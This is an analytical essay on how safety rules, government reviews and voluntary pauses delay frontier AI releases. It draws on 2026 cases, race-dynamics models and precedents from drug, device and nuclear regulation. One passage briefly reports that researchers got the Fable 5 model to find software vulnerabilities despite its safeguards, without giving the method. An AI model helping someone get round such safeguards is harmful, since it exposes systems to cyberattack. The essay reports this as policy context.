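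In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, because of an American order. Anthropic restored it for users globally on 1 July, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The EU's AI requirements were in force by then, though the EU could not yet impose fines, and the requirements did not keep the model offline longer in Europe than in the US.

### What compliance costs

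The simplest estimate is still Wilson's, which puts the cost of pre-release evaluations at no more than 0.3% of the cost of training the model. Wilson was arguing for mandatory testing and so had a reason to prefer a low figure. The estimate also leaves out the cost of lawyers, security and the staff who write the reports.

OpenAI's more recent *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that one part of the company's safety work, automated attempts to break the model's safeguards, used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip (an older Nvidia processor). At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, or 0.1% of a $1 billion training run. OpenAI wants customers and officials to think its testing is thorough, so it has no reason to understate the number.

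Safety work may slow AI development more by taking up staff time than by using computing power. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. Some of those people might otherwise have been improving Anthropic's models.

Neither company did this work because a disclosure law required it, so not all of it should be counted as a cost of regulation. The cost of SB 53 is only what a developer spends beyond its existing safety work. If this took a hypothetical 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 2% for one that had just passed the law's $500 million threshold. Fixed paperwork therefore matters more to a small frontier developer than to the leaders.

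### Review before release in the United States

The Trump administration had opposed state AI laws because it thought they would slow innovation. After Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the administration considered requiring the government to review the most capable models before release. It settled on a voluntary process, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

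President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of cyberattack skills to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

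The public may have to wait longer than 30 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that general release usually comes after the partner phase. If the government used its full 30 days and partners then had the model for two weeks, customers would get it 44 days after the government did, though some of that time could overlap with the developer's own preparations.

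#### GPT-5.6

The best-documented delay came before this process was finished. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It released the model to the public on 9 July, after the government's review, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026).

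Unlike most cases, this one has a stated date for when the release would otherwise have happened. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a 26 June post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was launching a limited preview that day "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". If his account is accurate, the request delayed the public release by 13 days.

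The government review probably delayed the launch by thirteen days at most. OpenAI kept testing the safeguards during the preview, and if it had launched openly instead, it might have found a problem that it then had to fix. OpenAI also had a reason to blame the government for the delay, since it objected to this kind of process becoming permanent. Its researchers already had the model during the wait, so there is little reason to think that the wait delayed the model's successor, Astra.

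#### Claude Fable 5

The order to suspend Fable 5 was separate from the voluntary review and used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, and the model was offline for 19 days.

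During that time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the safety benefit may have been small. The company was defending its product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. A White House official said the government had used export controls only after "begging them [Anthropic] for hours" to cooperate.

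The effect on Anthropic's own research was probably small. If a third of its researchers were foreign nationals who lost access and worked 10% more slowly with an older model, the company would lose about 0.6 days of research over 19 days. These assumptions are guesses, but the loss would have to be many times larger to match the interruption that customers experienced.

#### A voluntary process that companies may not feel free to refuse

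The administration finalised its framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a government review caused any of the wait between the announcement of Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its general release.

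Several commentators think the process is voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing system on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, and the Center for American Progress later agreed. Their agreement is more persuasive because the foundation leans right and the center leans left. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, but CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited sources who said the government was deciding which companies could have early access.

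Just Security, a legal publication, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory system because no statute supports one. That may be right, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the review, and a company that has just seen the government shut down a competitor's model has good reason to accept a two-week delay. The review is therefore better treated as a requirement when analyzing its effect on timing.

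*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The two cases give this forecast only limited support. Each restricted customers' access for less than three weeks, and neither stopped a company from training models. Repeated reviews could do more damage by reducing the revenue that pays for research, though nobody has measured this.

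A clearer process might even save time, because a company can plan around a review of known length but not an order with 90 minutes' notice. The Atlantic Council proposed that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model, put its evidence in writing, and let emergency orders expire after 30 days unless it renews them. The proposal's author acknowledged that it would not necessarily have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown.

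### Bills that would let the government block a model

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to give the government explicit power to block dangerous models. None has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and set up evaluations.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act differ in which decisions they would control. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would probably cause a delay only when the regulator intervened. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which could delay even a safe model if the regulator had too few evaluators to test it promptly.

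The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause. It would also let the government require limits on how quickly capabilities grow. That power could delay when a company first develops a capability, whereas requiring approval before release would have little effect on that date. Most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

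## How one company's delay affects its rivals

Most delays so far have affected one company while its competitors carried on, although a law can bind every developer in a country. How much one company's delay slows the industry depends on how far ahead that company was and what its rivals do in the meantime.

### How the lead limits the effect

Suppose company A would reach some capability three months before company B, its closest rival. If A is six weeks late, it still gets there first, and the industry's capability date slips by six weeks. If A is five months late, B gets there first, and the date slips by only three months. As long as B keeps to its own schedule:

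industry delay = min(A's delay, A's lead)

A rule that delays both companies by five months postpones the date a capability first arrives by five months. The formula also applies to countries, so a law that delays every American developer can postpone that date worldwide by at most America's lead over the best developer elsewhere.

A's delay here means how much later A reaches the capability. That delay can be much shorter than the pause that caused it, as Lifland estimated for Anthropic's pretraining delay.

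However, B may not keep to its schedule. Suppose B has 200 days of work left and A is five months late. If B works 10% faster because it sees a chance to take the lead, it finishes 18 days early, and the industry's date slips by 72 days instead of 90. If B works 10% slower, the date slips by 112 days.

When one company delays, a rival could slow down because it feels less pressure or because it has less to copy. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists free-riding on the front-runner's research among the advantages of entering a market late. A leader that stops releasing models gives its followers less to learn from.

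### A formal model of the race

Many people in AI worry more about a rival's safety than its speed. The best-known version of this argument is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

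A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

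*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The next table gives the chance of disaster under these formulas when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
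| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams, more enmity between them, and more information all raise the risk. The finding about information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it weakens the case for having companies publish measures of their progress.

The full-information case is the most relevant to a pause. At maximum enmity, a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 also reduces its safety from 0.5 to 0.25. A company that gives up some of its lead by pausing today may therefore take fewer precautions later.

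Each team's capability is fixed in the model, so it does not show that a pause makes rivals work faster. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development, which rules out a negative alignment tax. Finally, it assumes that a single race with one winner settles everything, whereas frontier companies have so far repeatedly overtaken each other. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, and that being first may be worth little in some markets. In that case, a company has less reason to cut safety for speed.

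### Whether racing is the best reply

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Several writers disagree with this description. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which is about rival states, argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather slow down if the other does, and races only if the other races.

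The table shows the difference with invented payoffs for one side.

| Game | Its own choice | Payoff if the rival slows down | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 4 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma | Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company scores one point more by racing whatever its rival does, so evidence about the rival's intentions doesn't change its best choice. In the trust dilemma, that evidence matters a great deal, because slowing down is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to slow down too.

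*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the objection to Anthropic and OpenAI as well as to the United States and China. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good for a company, "even selfishly". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up to stay ahead may gain less than it expects.

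The trust dilemma doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing is still the best response to a rival that will race anyway. Karnofsky takes a similar view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that slowing down might make sense for Anthropic if it could be sure the rest of the industry would do the same, but that he did not find this plausible. He doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what rivals would do.

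### How rivals have reacted

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence from a game in which paired human players competed for at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

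The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would take fewer risks than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. But in the fullest statistical model, covering 338 participants, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

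If companies behaved like these players, a leader's restraint could make its closest rival more careful, provided the rival could see it. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so the findings need to be tested in a new experiment. Unlike companies, the players also had no investors and could harm only themselves.

In August 2026, the two leading companies did not copy each other. Anthropic said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic delayed pretraining in November but gave its own reasons. This is weak evidence of how rivals usually respond, because it is one case and the companies had different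 problems to fix.

The August pause may also have had a commercial benefit. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left. If a pause helps a company keep its researchers, that partly offsets the time it loses by slowing down alone.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

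The usual example of caution putting a company at a disadvantage is Anthropic's delayed release of its chatbot Claude. Anthropic trained the first version in 2022 but did not release Claude to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic said that it had preferred to use the model for safety research, and that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

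The formula for a leader's delay applies here to the release date. If Claude could have launched in August 2022, for instance, Anthropic's decision to hold it back delayed public access to this kind of chatbot by about three months, until ChatGPT arrived. Waiting another four months after that did not lengthen the delay in public access. The decision may still have postponed the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT.

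Anthropic's loss from the decision is much less clear. ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot, but an unfamiliar company with an earlier product might not have had the same success. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, but he gave no figure for this case. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

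### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Safety frameworks have allowed for dangerous competitors from the start. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, when METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, it suggested that a developer could keep building more powerful models if its competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous. The developer would first have to exhaust its other options, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

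Anthropic's policy contained a looser version, under which the company might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). The Rundown AI reported that the clause was still in force in September 2026.

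Neither company appears to have announced using its clause. Anthropic came closest in February 2026, when it dropped its implied commitment to pause, partly because of competition. But it rewrote the policy instead of invoking an exception, and Karnofsky said the main reason was to fix flaws in the policy's design. In August, OpenAI raised its standards while its closest rival carried on, whereas its clause permits lowering them.

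In the example of companies A and B, such a clause would let A stop waiting once B had released its model, so a five-month wait would end after about three months. This would not change when the industry first reached the capability, because B would already have reached it, and it would keep A from falling another two months behind.

One careless release could loosen safeguards at several companies. If a third company, C, sells a model with weak protections, A might relax its requirements in response, and B could then cite both companies to justify relaxing its own. Whether this happens would depend largely on who decides if C's protections were "comparable", and at present each company decides that for itself.

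### The race to the top

Rivals can also copy a company's caution, which Amodei calls the race to the top. In his November essay, he wrote that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he wrote, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

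Customers may be the stronger incentive. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win business from large companies, because many of its steps to prevent catastrophes also made its models more reliable and easier to control. A rival that doesn't share Anthropic's worries could still take similar steps to win those customers.

The spread of safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one fits Amodei's account, as do other companies' filters against biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. According to Amodei, the White House had advocated similar steps across the industry by the end of November.

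This doesn't prove that Anthropic's example was the cause. Many companies promised their frameworks at the Seoul summit, which governments organised, and METR was promoting frameworks to the whole industry. Other companies may have built their filters independently. One company's weaker commitments can also lead others to follow, but the evidence doesn't show whether this has happened.

A delay at one company slows the industry more when rivals copy the practice that caused it. If company A adds a five-month safety gate, the industry is delayed by three months when company B doesn't adopt the gate and by five months when it does. Tests and misuse filters have spread most widely, and they cause little delay. No rival has publicly adopted Anthropic's 14-day waiting period.

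### Whether safety-minded companies sped up the field

Critics reply that companies founded to make AI safe have sped up the race by joining it. They were making this charge before Anthropic became successful. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI to an oil company that invents a fuel so potent that cities flood long before solar power is ready. OpenAI answered that more capable AI also speeds up alignment research, and that society adapts better to gradual change than to a sudden jump.

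Amodei accepts part of the criticism, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can also pull its rivals upwards.

Suppose that, in the example of A and B, B is the safety-minded company, three months behind A, and that without B, A's nearest rival would be six months behind. If A paused for five months, the industry's date would slip by five months without B, but only three with it. B has made A's caution less effective without building anything first. If B takes the lead, however, its own pauses begin to affect the industry's date, which they could not do while it was behind.

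Nobody knows how far behind the other companies would be if Anthropic had never existed. Many of its early staff came from OpenAI and might have stayed there, which would have made OpenAI faster and increased its lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams usually reduces the risk, which supports the critics' view. But a merged company would probably not have had Anthropic's safety policies, and the model leaves out such differences between teams.

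### Why insiders ask for shared rules

People inside the companies generally describe slowing down alone as very damaging to a company. In July 2026, 1,386 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist if it were needed. It did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

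By the evening of 28 July, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the statement, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. These percentages, reported in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, rely on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The statement therefore reflects the views of a concerned minority, although an unusually senior one.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, Axios reported. Their involvement makes the statement weaker evidence that acting alone would put a company at a disadvantage, since a company has an interest in saying that competition leaves it no choice. Within weeks, OpenAI slowed some of its work without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic did the same in November. The companies could evidently withstand a delay of some weeks, but they have not shown that they could withstand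 one of a year.

The leaders' later proposals make a similar distinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators immediately but left limits on the rate of progress to agreements between companies and, later, governments. He argued that coordination would gain time without giving up companies' commercial advantage or America's lead. Some of this coordination would need government support because it is legally difficult. One OpenAI signatory of the July statement mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

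OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped in September that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed such standards. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and the rules would be shared so that cautious companies didn't lose ground to faster ones.

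Calls for the whole industry to slow down are consistent with both sincere worry and self-interest. A rule that delays everyone equally leaves the leader in front, whereas a delay at one company gives its rivals a chance to catch up. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf did not think AI companies should be trusted to regulate themselves.

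A company gives up little by supporting a shared rule before anyone has written it. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI gave no number for the first threshold, no timetable and no means of enforcement. Amodei's proposals, published the same day, were more detailed and relied on legislation, which would bind competitors that had never agreed to slow down.

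## Evidence from other regulated industries

Economists have measured the effects of safety rules more directly in other industries than anyone has in AI. Those industries have many more companies, and some rules covered only part of an industry, leaving the rest for comparison. Most of the studies find that rules reduced or delayed new products, especially when a regulator had to approve each one before sale. Their estimates of the size of the effect differ because a new rule often follows an accident or a scientific advance that would have changed the industry anyway.

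### New drugs after 1962

In 1961 and 1962, doctors in Europe reported that thalidomide, a sedative, was causing severe birth defects. Congress responded by tightening American drug law, although the existing law had kept thalidomide off the US market. Under that law, companies had to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

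Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced in the US 41.5 drugs a year with chemical formulas nobody had sold before between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 amendments, Peltzman built a statistical model from 15 years of earlier data. It predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs companies had already developed. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

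The number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's model could explain that drop without any change in the law, but it also predicted a recovery that never came. The model put the shortfall in 1966–71 at 66%, while a comparison with Britain suggests a somewhat smaller effect. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. Peltzman thought the American law had also reduced the number of new drugs in Britain, which would explain some of the difference.

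Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that the model left out anything that might have made drugs harder to develop. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, become more cautious after thalidomide, or adopted more expensive safety tests as the science improved. They also found little support for the FDA's suggestion that only unimportant drugs were disappearing. New drugs' share of total sales fell too, from 20% for those introduced in 1957–61 to 5.5% for those introduced in 1967–71.

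Britain was the comparison group. It had good drug companies and had suffered directly from thalidomide, but until 1971 it did not require proof that a drug worked. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
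| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the US and 2.8 in Britain. If the British fall reflects everything except the American rules, those rules account for the remaining factor of about 2.1. In their full analysis, Grabowski and colleagues similarly estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Productivity fell faster in Britain than in the US after 1970, about when Britain tightened its own rules, which also suggests that regulation mattered.

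The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962, so the starting point is uncertain. Britain also introduced safety reviews in 1963, and its companies sold drugs in America. Regulation therefore probably caused some of the British fall too, which would make the estimate too low.

Part of the effect was delay. The FDA's average approval time for a new drug rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to the rough data available to Grabowski and colleagues. American companies adapted by introducing more of their discoveries in Britain first, so some of the delay affected only American patients.

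The closest AI equivalent to FDA drug approval would be a law requiring government approval before a model's release. But an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor, while an unapproved drug does little to help a company discover the next one. Release approval should therefore slow AI development less than it slowed drug development. The FDA's control over clinical trials is more like a limit on training or internal use, because it affected how soon companies could find out whether a drug worked.

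### Faster review

Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 charged companies a fee for each application, and the FDA used the money to hire staff and meet deadlines. Typical approval times fell from about two years to little more than one over the following decade. Approval times had already begun to fall before the law, but Berndt and colleagues concluded in 2005 that it had reduced them well beyond the earlier trend.

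The deadlines may have harmed safety by rushing reviews. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. A law that set deadlines for reviewing AI models could also lead to rushed reviews if the agency did not have enough evaluators.

China made a similar reform in 2015 to clear a backlog of drug applications. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Regulation for Innovation*, compared categories of drugs and found that applications and clinical trials surged in those with faster approval, but the drugs were hardly more original. Faster review seems to have encouraged companies to do more of the same kind of work, at least up to 2021.

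Regulators can also speed up development before a company applies for approval. The FDA gives some promising drugs a "breakthrough therapy" designation, and its staff then advise the developers more closely. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues) found that the programme shortened clinical development by 23% and did not affect the drugs' later safety record. A drug that would have spent five years in trials would finish about 14 months sooner. The FDA chooses drugs that already look promising, so the programme might save less time if it covered every drug.

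*Peltzman Revisited* examines two more recent cases. Easier approval for generic drug makers after 2017 increased competition and lowered prices. It also weakened the incentive to invent drugs, but consumers still gained overall. The paper estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Those benefits show how valuable saving a few months can be in a pandemic, but they don't help estimate how long review normally delays a product.

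### The first device of its kind

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first medical device in a new category spent 34% longer in FDA approval than later devices, or an extra 7.2 months. Earlier research on drugs had found an advantage for the first of a kind.

Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, so the need to study new technology more carefully explains little of the delay. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports Stern's point that drugs are fairly similar to one another and regulators have decades of experience with them, whereas devices vary widely. Often the regulator had no guidelines for a new category. The finding about approval times reflects a distinction in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* between uncertainty about how a product works and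 uncertainty about what an application has to contain. An agency can reduce the second kind by publishing instructions.

The extra wait cost companies about $6.7 million, on top of an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage due to FDA regs*. Smaller private companies made 14% of the later devices but only 7% of the first ones. The delay may have discouraged them, although small companies may also lack the money to develop a new kind of device.

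This may be the most useful finding for frontier AI, because the most capable models are often the first to have some dangerous ability. Neither the developer nor a regulator has reviewed such a model before, and Anthropic found it hardest to judge its models when they were close to a threshold. But Stern compared only devices that needed approval, so the extra 7.2 months measures the disadvantage of going first, not the delay that the approval system causes for every device.

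Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, comes closer to measuring that wider effect. The FDA relaxed its rules for some established types of device but not for others. The deregulated types gained more new technologies, of better quality, and attracted more new companies than the rest. The effect on new technologies was greatest among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. This comparison is better than a before-and-after one, but the FDA presumably chose devices it already understood well, so the result may not apply to a technology whose risks are still unclear.

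The benefits of slower approval can also outweigh the delay. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality Information*, Grennan and Town compared the US with the European Union, which required less testing of medical devices before sale. The extra US testing delayed products but gave buyers valuable information about which ones worked. In their economic model, the US policy was indistinguishable from the best possible one, and Europe would have benefited from more testing.

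Europe has since tightened its rules. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until that year the claim that the new rules reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes two newer sources, an economic model and a survey of manufacturers. In the model, three extra years of patent protection for the riskiest devices would increase development effort for the European market by about 13%. This suggests how much lost sales time might matter, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the survey still relies on self-report.

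### Nuclear power stations

American nuclear power plants became much slower and more expensive to build as safety rules multiplied. *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*, published by the Energy Information Administration in 1986, covered 75 plants. Average construction time rose from 91 months for plants begun in 1966–67 to 132 months for those begun in 1974–75, and the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about $700 to about $3,100, in 1982 dollars.

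Estimates of how much of this increase was due to regulation vary widely. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by the American think tank IFP, cites a 1980 study that attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to new rules. On a starting cost of $700, a 176% increase is about $1,230, or half of the $2,400 increase that the Energy Information Administration found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods.

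The Energy Information Administration could not separate regulation from other causes of higher costs. It used construction start dates as a proxy for the amount of regulation, but the industry was also gaining experience over those years. Longer construction times were associated with higher costs, but both rule changes and poor management can delay construction. Power companies that managed their own construction had costs about 35% lower than those that hired an outside manager, even though all of them had the same national safety regulator, which suggests that management affected costs.

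*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) found that 72% of the increase in a standard plant's cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules required some of this work, but the paper does not estimate how much for the whole plant.

One study of nuclear plant construction broke down the causes of rising costs only for the containment building, the steel and concrete structure around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The study attributed about 30% of that increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction, and another 30% to research and development, which included design changes. The remaining 40% or so came from workers becoming less productive for other reasons, such as low morale and missing materials. Some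 of the design changes were also for safety, so safety rules probably caused more than 30% of the increase.

The 30% comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues' analysis of the containment building's direct costs, which made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Writers sometimes apply it to the whole plant, as IFP does, but the containment building is the largest safety structure on the site, so safety rules may have affected it more than other parts.

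Building a nuclear reactor, including planning and licensing, took 6 or 7 years in the late 1960s and 10 or 11 by the end of the 1970s, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979).

Rules often changed while nuclear plants were under construction, which could force builders to redo finished work. IFP reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. An engineer can easily design a beam with a hole for a pipe, but if a rule about the pipe changes after the beam is in place, builders may have to cut the beam or redesign the piping while other crews wait. Even so, a 1980 study found that nuclear construction workers lost more time to missing materials and tools (11 hours a week) than to redoing work (5.75 hours).

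Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the cost increase was a policy choice, since several other countries avoided anything similar. Their experience makes the technology itself an unlikely cause. But countries also differ in how they organise construction and how often they repeat a design, so the comparison doesn't show how much safety rules contributed.

Frontier AI is less exposed to changing rules in one respect, because a company trains a model in months and can update its safeguards afterwards. The exception is pretraining, because a new rule requiring developers to remove dangerous material from training data might force a company that had just finished a large run to start again.

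### The pause in recombinant DNA research

The best-known research pause concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments, because an altered bacterium might spread disease. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could proceed with precautions matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976.

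The field then grew rapidly. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced with its partners in 1978 that they had produced human insulin in bacteria, and the FDA approved the product in 1982. Supporters of an AI pause can fairly cite this as a case in which a short pause did not prevent rapid progress.

The dates can't show whether the pause slowed research, because the request went to every laboratory and left no comparison group. Without the pause, scientists might have produced human insulin several months earlier, or at the same time. The same problem affects the more hopeful claim that the pause sped up the field by reassuring the public. Testing that claim would require a similar field in which scientists faced the same fears but didn't pause.

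The race to make insulin offers a little more evidence. A Harvard team worked with natural genetic material, and American guidelines on human genes were so strict that the team travelled to a high-security laboratory in England for the crucial experiment. Genentech's partners built the gene from chemicals, an approach the guidelines restricted less, and succeeded first. The rules apparently slowed the Harvard team, but they may not have delayed the first success.

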